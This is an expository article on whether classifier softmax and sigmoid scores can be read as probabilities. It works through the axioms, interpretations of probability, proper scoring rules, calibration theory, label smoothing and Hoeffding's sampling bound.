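# Softmax and sigmoid outputs as probabilities: classifier scores, calibration and relative frequency

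## What softmax and sigmoid compute, and what "probability" can mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many weights that training adjusts using correctly labeled examples. For each class, the network computes a logit, which can be any real number. Softmax or sigmoid then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1, which most people who work with classifiers call probabilities. People naturally read a score of 0.867 for "cat" as an 86.7% chance that there is a cat in the picture.

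Whether softmax and sigmoid outputs can fairly be read as probabilities depends on what "probability" means, and writers disagree. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes for university students, teaches that a classifier's output is the likelihood that its prediction is correct. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), a paper proposing a new way to train networks, denies that the outputs are probabilities "in the strictly statistical sense". The two are partly talking about different things, and telling those things apart requires the arithmetic and a few definitions.

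### From logits to scores

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. The input is a greyscale image of two by two pixels, so four numbers, and the classes are cat, chicken and dog. For each class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get that class's logit. The three logits therefore require twelve weights and three constants. A deep network does much more computation before this step, but its last layer usually has much the same form.

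A logit can be negative or far above 1, and a classifier's logits need not add up to any fixed number. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which the predicted probability that someone buys a house rises with the number of bedrooms, so for a mansion it can exceed 1. *Softmax Is Not an Artificial Trick* (Qin and Kim, 2019) gives the same reason for not calling the raw outputs probabilities.

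Softmax repairs this in two moves. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the score of class i is

sᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

For logits of 4 for cat, 2 for chicken and 0 for dog, softmax first raises e to the power of each logit, giving 54.598, 7.389 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum, 62.987, to get 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The last column below shows sigmoid applied to each logit separately.

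| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Softmax score | Separate sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.598 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Chicken | 2 | 7.389 | 0.117 | 0.881 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.500 |
| Sum | | 62.987 | 1.000 | 2.363 |

Softmax always gives the largest score to the class with the largest logit, so it isn't needed just to find the top class. The scores depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits leaves every score unchanged. If the cat logit is 2 higher than the chicken logit, the cat score is e² (about 7.4) times the chicken score, whatever the dog logit is.

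Sigmoid handles a single yes-or-no question with a single logit:

σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ maps a logit of 2 to 7.389 / 8.389, or 0.881. *Interpreting logits* (Bhaskhar, 2020) shows that softmax over two classes with logits z and 0 gives σ(z) for the first class and 1 − σ(z) for the second.

The statistical origin of the word "logit" makes the scores sound more like probabilities than the arithmetic warrants. In statistics the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) presents sigmoid as the inverse of the logit and softmax as the extension of sigmoid to several classes. Machine learning uses the word for any number that goes into softmax or sigmoid. A sigmoid output of 0.881 gives odds of 0.881 to 0.119, or about 7.4 to 1, whose logarithm is the final layer's score of 2.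 But that score is the log-odds of cat only if the sigmoid output is the probability of cat.

The use of the exponential is also a choice. Zhang and colleagues trace it to physics, where Boltzmann used it to describe how gas molecules spread over energy states, with a temperature that makes the spread more or less even. They also mention an older alternative from statistics, the probit model, which they pass over because it works less well and is harder to optimise. Halving the logits before applying softmax is equivalent to doubling the temperature. The logits become (2, 1, 0) and the scores become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order is the same, but the score for cat falls from 0.867 to 0.665. The softmax formula gives no reason to prefer one set of scores over the other.

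### Why the scores always obey the axioms

In 1933 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out the rules that nearly all of probability theory now uses. They start from a sample space, the set of all outcomes that could occur. For one roll of a die that is the numbers 1 to 6. An event is any subset of the sample space, such as "an even number". A function P that gives each event a number is a probability function if it meets three conditions:

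- no event gets a negative number;
- the whole sample space gets 1;
- if two events cannot both occur, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their two numbers.

(For infinite sample spaces Kolmogorov extended the third condition to endless sequences of events, which makes no difference to a classifier with a finite list of classes.)

Let the sample space be the listed classes, cat, chicken and dog, and give each set of classes the sum of its softmax scores. Powers of e are positive, so no event gets a negative number. The scores share a denominator equal to the sum of their numerators, so they add up to 1. Additivity holds because each set's number is the sum of the scores of its classes. For example, "cat or dog" gets 0.867 + 0.016 = 0.883, which is also 1 minus the score for chicken.

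That proof doesn't depend on photographs, labels or training, so it also holds for a network with random weights. Such networks can heavily favor one class. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of dogs and cats through small untrained image networks and recorded what fraction of the pictures each network classed as dogs. In networks with ReLU units and max pooling, a common design, the fraction was most often either 0% or 100%, while in networks with tanh units and average pooling it was most often about half. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) describes the same imbalance arising even when the classes are statistically identical. An untrained network can therefore class every picture as a dog while its scores satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms.

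Quantities that are not probabilities can also obey the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that mass, length and area do so once they are divided by their total. If three potatoes weigh 867, 117 and 16 grams, their shares of the kilogram satisfy the axioms just as the scores for cat, chicken and dog do, but nobody would call the first potato's share a probability. The total of 1 also covers only the classes on the list. If the classifier is shown a fox, the scores for cat, chicken and dog still sum to 1.

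*Be Careful What You Backpropagate* (2017) argues that lying between 0 and 1 and summing to one is not enough to make softmax outputs probabilities, because one could train a network without softmax, normalise its outputs afterwards, and meet the same conditions. That seems right. The paper also claims that softmax outputs are true probabilities only if the data within each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an assumption in the original derivation of softmax. This is too strict, because log loss, the usual training penalty, pushes scores towards class frequencies without assuming that shape.

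The separate sigmoid scores in the table sum to 2.363, which is a fault only if the classes exclude each other, as with an animal that must be a cat, a chicken or a dog. Sometimes several labels can be true at once. A film can be both a comedy and a romance, and a chest X-ray can show more than one disease. Bhaskhar describes the usual approach, which is to treat each label as its own yes-or-no question with its own sigmoid. Each question then has a sample space of two outcomes, present and absent, whose scores sum to 1. The axioms require a total of 1 only for outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility, and "pneumonia" and "fractured rib" do neither. If the three scores in the table were the true probabilities of three such labels, 2.363 would be the average number of labels per image.

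### Populations and frequencies

To interpret a number that behaves like a probability as the probability *of* something, we have to specify what the sample space contains in the world. For a classifier, it contains every possible pair of an input and its label, such as a photograph and what it shows. A population is a source of such pairs, represented formally by a distribution over the sample space that gives how often each pair occurs. Textbooks sometimes equate the two (Zhang and colleagues say that the sample space "would be the population of interest"), but different populations can share a sample space. For example, a vet's waiting room and a farmyard camera can draw on the same sample space of possible animal pictures and have very different shares of chickens.

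Relative frequency is the share of cases in a collection in which an event occurs. The simplest way to connect probability to the world is to define it as the relative frequency in some actual, finite collection. John Venn, the nineteenth-century logician, took this view of male and female births, writing that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Its great merit is that we can find probabilities by counting. But small collections give implausible answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and got 40 heads. Most people would say that the probability of heads was still 0.5, but if those tosses are the whole collection, the finite view makes it 0.4.

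So other frequentists let the collection grow without end. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises built his theory on mass phenomena and repeated events, such as games of chance or attributes in a large population. He identified probability with the value that the relative frequency approaches as the number of cases grows forever. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses, the share of heads was 0.5007, which illustrates the kind of settling he had in mind. But nobody has an infinite run of tosses, so probability becomes the frequency that *would* emerge if the sequence continued, and it is not obvious that there is always a fact about what that would be. The order of the cases also matters, because reordering an infinite sequence of heads and tails can make its running frequency approach any value.

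The limiting frequency is still close to what machine learning needs, because one could go on sampling a population in the sense above indefinitely. In its objection, *Beyond Backpropagation* defines probability as the ratio of a given outcome to all outcomes, and argues that no training set can come close to covering the sample space, since one can add noise to any image and make endless new images. This is true, and it limits what a finite sample can establish. But the population can still have a frequency for the score to match, even though counting the training set is not enough to determine it.

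Valdenegro-Toro defines probability as the number of ways an event can happen divided by the total number of events, and a few lines later applies the term to softmax outputs. That is the classical definition of de Moivre and Laplace, which counts *possible* outcomes and treats them as equally likely. It suits dice, which are symmetrical, but not a classifier, because it would give cat, chicken and dog a third each for every photograph. A classifier's score could plausibly match a frequency, which is also a ratio but is taken over the cases that actually occur.

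### Degree of belief

In a different tradition, probability measures how confident someone is. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded it in the 1920s and 1930s, tied confidence to betting. On their account, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone whose prices violate the probability axioms can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose someone uses the separate sigmoid scores in the table as their ticket prices for an animal that must be exactly one of the three. They would pay 0.982 + 0.881 + 0.500 = 2.363 for three tickets, exactly one of which pays 1, and lose 1.363 whatever the animal is. A person can avoid Dutch books and still be wrong about the world, so Ramsey wanted more than consistency.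 If one habitually judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, he wrote, the best degree of belief to have about a given yellow toadstool is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This makes frequency the standard for judging beliefs. A classifier does not bet, so the question on this view is whether the person reading its score would be justified in adopting it as their own degree of belief.

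### Four readings of a score of 0.9

Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays gives one patient's image a score of 0.9 for pneumonia. X is the image, Y is the true label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and s(X) is the score. Someone who calls the 0.9 a probability might mean any of the following.

1. The formal reading: 0.9 is a number that obeys the axioms. It lies between 0 and 1, and the score for "no pneumonia" is 0.1.
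2. The same-score reading: among all cases in the population that get a score of 0.9, nine in ten have pneumonia. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | s(X) = 0.9) = 0.9. A classifier for which this holds at every score is calibrated.
3. The same-input reading: among all cases in the population with exactly this image x, nine in ten have pneumonia. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = x) = 0.9. This is the conditional class probability.
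4. The single-case reading: for this patient, now, the chance of pneumonia is 0.9, or 0.9 is the degree of belief that the evidence warrants.

The same-score reading is the easiest to explain in practical terms. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) asks how a prediction of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 when the event will simply occur or not. He answers that one expects about 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 to occur, and about 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9, though the predictions don't identify which ones.

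The same-input reading is stronger than the same-score reading. If the score equals the conditional class probability for every image, then the same-score reading follows by averaging over the images that share a score. The reverse does not hold, because images that share a score of 0.9 can have different conditional probabilities of pneumonia.

Even the frequency for an identical image need not be the right probability for one patient, who also has an age, a temperature and perhaps a cough that the classifier never received. Frequentists and those who treat probabilities as degrees of belief disagree about such single cases. The philosopher Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises, remarked that on von Mises's definition one can sensibly ask for the probability of a six with a particular die, because its past and possible future throws form a collective, but that asking for the probability of a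 six on the next throw would be meaningless. Read strictly, the definition would also make it meaningless to interpret any classifier score as the probability for a single case. Someone who thinks in degrees of belief can interpret the score that way, but must explain what makes 0.9 the right degree. Both views also require choosing a reference class, the group of cases in which one counts.

Much of the confusion over softmax comes from switching between these readings. Valdenegro-Toro writes the output as the probability of the class given the input, which is the same-input reading, and then equates it with the probability that the prediction is correct, which people usually check by grouping cases with similar scores. Bhaskhar checks that sigmoid satisfies the formal requirements and takes a score of 0.7 to mean 70% confidence that the class is the right one for the given input, but meeting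 those requirements does not justify that interpretation. For Höltgen, every probability, even a casino's 1 in 20 for a twenty-sided die, comes from some method that simplifies the situation and then calculates, so a classifier's score can be a probability in the same sense. The usefulness of such numbers depends on whether they add up to the count of events that actually occur in the sets of cases one cares about, and softmax alone does not guarantee this.

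Softmax and sigmoid outputs are always probabilities under the formal reading, because the functions guarantee it for trained and random networks alike. That reading therefore gives almost no information about a particular network. The substantive disagreement over whether an output "is a probability" concerns readings 2 to 4.

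## Why training on labels pushes scores towards class frequencies

Even a network with random weights produces softmax scores that add up to 1, so any link between a score and a real-world frequency has to come from training. Training begins with labelled examples, such as chest X-rays that doctors have marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A program runs some of the examples through the network, computes a penalty from the scores and labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual penalty is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. The loss is 0.105 for a score of 0.9, 0.693 for a score of 0.5, and 4.605 for a score of 0.01.

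Each X-ray is labelled yes or no, never "70%". Even so, the score with the lowest average loss is the frequency of yes labels, and this is the main argument for reading scores as probabilities.

### Where the expected log loss is lowest

Suppose that many patients in the population have exactly the same X-ray image, and that a share q of them have pneumonia. This q is the conditional class probability for the image. The classifier receives nothing but the image, so it gives all these patients the same score p. Each patient with pneumonia adds a loss of −ln p and each patient without it adds −ln(1 − p). The average is

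L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The second derivative, q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², is always positive, so the curve has a single lowest point, at the frequency q. For q = 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 at p = 0.7, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.765 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 it is 1.389, because each of the 30% of cases without pneumonia has a loss of 4.605.

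The derivative of log loss with respect to the logit is the score minus the label, where the label is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. Suppose ten patients have identical images, seven of them have pneumonia, and the current score is 0.9. In a gradient descent step, each of the seven raises the logit in proportion to 0.1, and each of the other three lowers it in proportion to 0.9. The totals are 0.7 upwards and 2.7 downwards, so the score falls. At a score of 0.7, the frequency of pneumonia among these patients, both totals are 2.1 and the score stays the same.

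With more than two classes, the expected loss is −q₁ ln s₁ − … − qₙ ln sₙ, where qᵢ is the frequency of class i and sᵢ is its score. The loss is lowest when every score equals the frequency of its class.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency. If no other forecast does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is squared error, the square of the difference between label and score. For a frequency of q its expected value is

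q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The classifier has no influence on q(1 − q), and the other term vanishes at p = q.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property, including absolute error, which is the distance between label and score. The table gives the expected penalty when the true frequency is 0.7.

| Score given | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
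| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Under absolute error, the best score is 1 whenever the class frequency is above one half. A classifier that minimised this error would output 0s and 1s, which would still obey Kolmogorov's axioms but have almost nothing to do with frequencies. The case for reading scores as probabilities therefore depends on the choice of penalty at least as much as on softmax.

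In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, Gruber (2025) traces proper scores through more than seventy years of work, including Brier's (1950) paper on weather forecasts and papers by McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971). He adds that people often use proper scores without knowing it.

### Bridle, Richard and Lippmann

Around 1990 most people trained classification networks on squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The outputs did not have to be positive or sum to 1. Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, proposed leaving the trained network unchanged and using a separate statistical procedure to convert its outputs into probabilities.

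The speech-recognition researcher John Bridle changed the network instead. His paper from the same year, *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, starts from the fact, which he described as well known, that squared error is lowest when the output equals the expected value of the target. With targets of 0 and 1, that expected value is the conditional class probability. Bridle therefore thought a classifier should output these probabilities, and he looked for an output layer that could represent them. He ruled out separate sigmoids because their outputs need not sum to 1. He chose the normalised exponential and named it softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value.

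Bridle then replaced squared error with the log of the output for the correct class, and gave a second justification for this choice. Suppose the network picks a class at random, using its outputs as the probabilities. The probability that it gets every training label right is the product of its outputs for the correct classes, and making this product as large as possible makes the total log loss as small as possible. He called softmax and log loss "natural partners". With this pairing, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the output minus the target, as in the example of the ten patients.

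Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, collected the theory and tested it, using "Bayesian probability" to mean the conditional class probability. They credited the two-class result for squared error to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, cited several newer derivations for many classes, and gave short proofs for squared error and log loss. They also pointed out that outputs far from 0 and 1 may simply mean that the classes overlap. People had been treating outputs as yes-or-no signals and taking such values as a sign that a network needed more training.

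Richard and Lippmann ran simulations with single-number inputs drawn from bell-shaped curves they had chosen, so they could calculate the true probability at every point. With 4,000 training samples per class and 24 hidden units, the outputs of a standard network followed the true curves closely. The fit was worst where inputs were rare, because errors there add little to the total penalty. The outputs summed to nearly 1 although they were not constrained to, and Richard and Lippmann suggested that normalisation like Bridle's might be unnecessary. Fewer samples (3,000 and then 1,000 per class) and smaller networks (12 and then 4 hidden units) made the estimates worse. Squared error and log loss did about equally well, but only after careful tuning of how far each update moved the weights.

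### What the derivation assumes

The proof that the minimum lies at q assumes that the loss is averaged over the whole population, that the model can give each input any score, and that training reaches the minimum. In Richard and Lippmann's simulations, the estimates got worse when the amount of data, the size of the network or the tuning of the updates was inadequate. Accurate estimates also required the training data to contain the classes in their true proportions, because otherwise the minimum lies at the class frequencies in the training data rather than in the population.

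A model that is too rigid can be poorly calibrated even with unlimited data. The user guide of the software library scikit-learn described logistic regression, which applies sigmoid to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, as well calibrated because it minimises log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is not true in general, using a counterexample with a single numerical input x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true frequency of positives is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

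Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the one with the lowest log loss here is roughly σ(1.45x). At x = 0.76 it gives a score of 0.75, but only half of the cases there are positive. In this example, a model with a weight of zero would score every case 0.5 and be perfectly calibrated. Minimising log loss leads to the S-curve instead, because it separates the outer regions and so has a lower loss overall.

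Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that minimising a proper loss, even over a limited family of models, finds the member closest to the true frequencies, under a measure of distance that depends on the loss. The remaining loss does not show how close that member is, because a high loss may mean either that the outcome is nearly random given the input or that it follows a fixed rule too complicated for the family to express.

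### One label per input

A more flexible model avoids that problem, but training can push its scores towards 0 or 1. Outside simulations, the exact same image almost never appears twice, so a training set has one label for each image. The frequency of pneumonia for each image in the training set is therefore 0 or 1, and by the derivation above, so is the best score.

Suppose a training set contains ten similar but not identical scans, seven of which show pneumonia. A model that cannot tell them apart has to give them all the same score, and 0.7 gives the lowest average loss, 0.611. A model that can recognise each scan individually can score the seven close to 1 and the three close to 0, and its loss approaches zero. If it then gives a score of 0.99 to new scans of the same kind, of which 70% show pneumonia, its average loss on them is 1.389. So in practice, a score can reflect a class frequency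 only if the model treats a number of cases alike.

Training keeps pushing scores towards the extremes after the classifier gets every training example right. The cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has a cat score of 0.867 and a loss of 0.143. Doubling all the logits raises the score to 0.982 and cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again raises the score to 0.9997. Once the correct class has the largest logit in every training example, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example, so the loss can always be reduced further and no set of weights minimises it. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) likewise describes the minimum of log loss as unreachable when each example is labelled with a single correct class.

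On new data, the top class is sometimes wrong, and the same scaling then increases the loss. If the photograph actually shows a chicken, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it became increasingly confident during training about the test pictures it got wrong. They attribute this to growth in the weights, which enlarges the logits. Guo and colleagues had already linked the poor calibration of networks to this process in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that a network can overfit log loss, so that its loss on new data rises while its accuracy there keeps improving, which means a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the problem.

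Good calibration on the training set does not show that a network will be well calibrated on new examples. A network that has memorised its training labels gives scores near 1 to classes that are correct nearly every time, so it is well calibrated on those examples. In a training run shown in *ESD* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration during training, calibration error fell towards zero on the training set while rising on the test set.

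### Błasiok and colleagues' weaker condition

The full argument needs an unlimited sample and a perfect model, so it is puzzling that some large networks trained on log loss are fairly well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require the model to be close to the true conditional class probabilities. It concerns adjustments that depend only on the score, such as replacing every score of 0.9 with 0.7.

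Under a strictly proper loss, a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when applying a function to its scores cannot lower its expected loss. Suppose the event occurs in only 70% of the cases with a score of 0.9. Changing those scores to 0.7 cuts their average log loss from 0.765 to 0.611, and the same kind of correction lowers the expected loss of any miscalibrated classifier. If the event does occur in 90% of those cases, 0.9 already gives the lowest expected loss for that group, and any other score would raise it.

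A network cannot be expected to represent every conceivable adjustment, including ones that jump wildly between neighbouring scores. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual corrections: if two scores differ by 0.1, the corrections to them may differ by at most 0.1. They call the most that such corrections can take off the expected loss the post-processing gap. To measure miscalibration they use smooth calibration error. For each case, take the label minus the score and multiply it by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies gradually with the score. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any such choice of weights can produce, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier. For squared error their main theorem is

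(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The left-hand inequality matters most here, and its proof is short. If the average of w × (label − score) is β for some weighting w, then adding βw to each score changes the expected squared error by −2β² plus β² times the average of w². Since w is always between −1 and 1, the error drops by at least β². So if a classifier's calibration error is 0.1, adjusting its scores can reduce its squared error by at least 0.01, and a classifier whose squared error can't be reduced that much must have a calibration error below 0.1. The bound is tight because if every score is 0.6 and the event happens half the time, correcting the scores to 0.5 lowers the squared error from 0.26 to 0.25.

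For log loss, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1 if no gradual correction of the logits, by at most 4 in either direction, can lower the expected loss by more than 0.02. The logistic regression example fails this test because moving its middle scores towards 0.5 would lower its loss. Logistic regression cannot apply such a correction itself.

A deep network can represent a gradual correction of its logit with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a developer who could noticeably improve a network's test loss by adding a layer would have done so, and that long training would probably have achieved the same gain. They call this link to real networks heuristic. They prove a result for a simpler case, in which training minimises squared error plus a complexity penalty of strength λ. If the family of models includes every gradual correction of its members, and each correction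 adds at most 1 to the complexity, the trained model's smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

The condition is about the loss on the population, while training lowers the loss on a sample. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers. Those classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, so having no room to improve on the training set was little evidence that they had none on new data. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a version for finite samples. Their bound on the population error is the sum of three terms. The first depends on the regularisation and on how far training stopped short of the minimum, the second shrinks as the sample grows, and the third depends on how well the family of models can fit random labels. For a network that can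 memorise its training set, the third term is so large that the bound is useless. For kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, they found that the assumption that the family includes its own corrections holds for one common kernel with one-dimensional inputs. It generally fails otherwise, though a weaker guarantee still holds.

The 2023 theorems cover only yes-or-no labels. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding equivalence for the score of the top class when there are many classes. They assume that trained models meet the condition, and support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements and with experiments on language models.

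Even where the condition holds, it supports only the same-score reading, that a score matches the class frequency among cases given that score. A classifier that gives every patient the overall share of pneumonia, say 0.07, meets the condition because no adjustment to that number can improve it, but it also gives 0.07 to a patient with an obviously diseased lung.

### Label smoothing moves the minimum

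Developers often change the labels to reduce the push towards extreme scores. Label smoothing takes a share ε from the correct class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the correct class gets 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. The toolkit *probly* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 in its benchmark. With two classes, ε = 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05.

Log loss with such targets is lowest where the score equals the average target. At an input where a class has frequency q, the average target is q(1 − ε + ε/K) + (1 − q)ε/K, which simplifies to

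(1 − ε)q + ε/K

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and two classes, a class frequency of 0.7 gives a best score of 0.68, and a frequency of 1 gives 0.95. With ten classes, a frequency of 1 gives 0.91. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020), a paper on varying the amount of smoothing between inputs, shows that smoothing has the same effect on average as flipping some labels at random. The scores then estimate class frequencies in a population with deliberately corrupted labels.

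Label smoothing stops the logits from growing without limit. With two classes, one label per image and ε = 0.1, the best logit for a positive image is ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, instead of infinite. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing encourages a model to be less confident on all samples, including those where high confidence was right. When smoothing improves calibration on new data, it does so because its pull towards equal scores offsets the push towards extreme ones. The size of that push varies between networks, so a fixed ε of 0.1 will not match it in all of them.

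Reversing the formula, as q = (s − ε/K)/(1 − ε), where s is the score, can recover the frequency but can also give values outside the range 0 to 1. A score of 0.68 gives back 0.7, but a trained network can produce a score of 0.99, which becomes 1.04, with −0.04 for the other class. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, regard this as a reason not to use the reversed score as a probability. They propose applying the smoothing formula to the network's scores as well as to the targets when computing the loss. The smoothed scores and targets then match when the unsmoothed score equals q, so the loss is again smallest at the true frequency. In their comparison on a neural network, this version gave better probability estimates and better classification than ordinary label smoothing.

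## What a finite training set can and cannot show about the whole sample space

Log loss is lowest at the true class frequencies only when it is averaged over the whole population, but a training set is only a sample. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training photographs. Each consists of 3,072 numbers, for the red, green and blue brightness of 1,024 pixels, and each number has 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible pictures of that size.

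*Beyond Backpropagation* bases its objection to calling a classifier's outputs probabilities on the gap between a finite training set and the whole sample space. It also makes the stronger claim that a finite set of samples has no clear, specific relation to an infinite sample space. As an example, it says that anyone can expand a set of images several times over, "or even infinitely", by adding noise to existing ones.

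The paper's ratio over all outcomes would not suit a classifier in any case. Nearly all of the 10^7398 possible pictures look like television static, which a camera in a vet's waiting room would never produce. The share of cats among possible pictures is therefore irrelevant to whether the next animal through the door is a cat.

No training set covers the whole sample space, but a poll can estimate how a population will vote without interviewing every voter. An argument based on the finite size of the training set therefore depends on the claim that a finite sample has no clear relation to the whole. That claim is false for averages over a population and close to right for single inputs.

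### Noisy copies are not new cases

Suppose someone draws 100 photographs at random from a population and 70 of them show cats. They then make 100 noisy copies of each, for 10,000 images in total. Every copy keeps its original's label, so the share of cats is still exactly 70%, and it would be 70% with a million copies of each. If the true share in the population is 60%, the original sample was 10 percentage points too high by chance, and adding copies doesn't reduce that error.

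The margin of error for a sampled share depends on the number of independent draws, where the label of one case gives no information about the label of the next. By the inequality below, the share in 100 independent draws lies within 0.136 of the true share at least 95% of the time. With 10,000 independent draws, the margin shrinks to 0.014. The 10,000 noisy images still have a margin of 0.136 because each copy's label follows entirely from its original's, so they contain only 100 independent draws.

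The noise example shows that the number of images is a poor measure of evidence, but it does not show that a sample has no relation to its population. Developers add noise to make a network's answers stable under small changes. When they do so, they assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its label, and that assumption adds information that doesn't come from the sample.

### Why the size of the population drops out

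The relation that the sceptic finds missing has been in textbooks since the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums of independent quantities that each stay within fixed limits. For labels of 0 and 1 it is simple. Let q be the share of cats in the population, q̂ the share among n independent random cases, and t any margin of error. Then

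P(|q̂ − q| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the right-hand side is 0.00067. An error of 0.02 or more therefore happens in fewer than 7 of every 10,000 such samples, whether the population has a million members or infinitely many.

The proof makes it clear why the size of the population never appears.

1. Choose a positive number s, and for each sample add up (label − q) over its n cases and compute e^(s × sum). If the sampled share is too high by t or more, this quantity is at least e^(snt).
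2. A positive quantity can reach a level c in at most a fraction (its average)/c of samples. So the probability of an error that large is at most the average of e^(s × sum), divided by e^(snt).
3. Because the draws are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per case. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), simply because a label lies between 0 and 1.
4. The bound is therefore e^(ns²/8 − snt). It is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Doubling it covers errors in the other direction.

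The population matters only in step 3, and there only through the range of the labels.

Real samples usually come from a finite population, without repeated cases. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) restates Hoeffding's result that his bound also holds for this kind of sampling, along with a sharper version that Robert Serfling proved in 1974, which replaces n by n/(1 − (n − 1)/N) for a population of N. A sample of 10,000 from a population of 20,000 then has an exponent of about −16 and a bound of 0.0000002. For a population of a trillion, the correction changes n by about one part in a hundred million. A larger population therefore makes estimation harder, but the bound never rises above Hoeffding's original one.

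Hoeffding's bound is also loose. If cats make up half of the population, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more with 10,000 cases is about 0.00006, roughly a tenth of the bound. The gap is much larger for rare classes, and Bardenet and Maillard discuss a bound due to Bernstein that uses the variance as well as the range. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. Hoeffding's bound on the chance that a sample of 10,000 overestimates this share by 0.005 or more is 0.61, which is too large to be useful, while Bernstein's is 0.00002.

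### What the bound requires

The cases must be random draws from the population in question, because a larger sample does not correct a biased method of selection. The quantity to be measured must also be fixed before the draw.

Training violates the second condition. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares training to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. A poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's eye by luck, and with enough poor archers, one of them will probably do so and be picked. The archers are the candidate classifiers, and the trial shots are their predictions on the training data.

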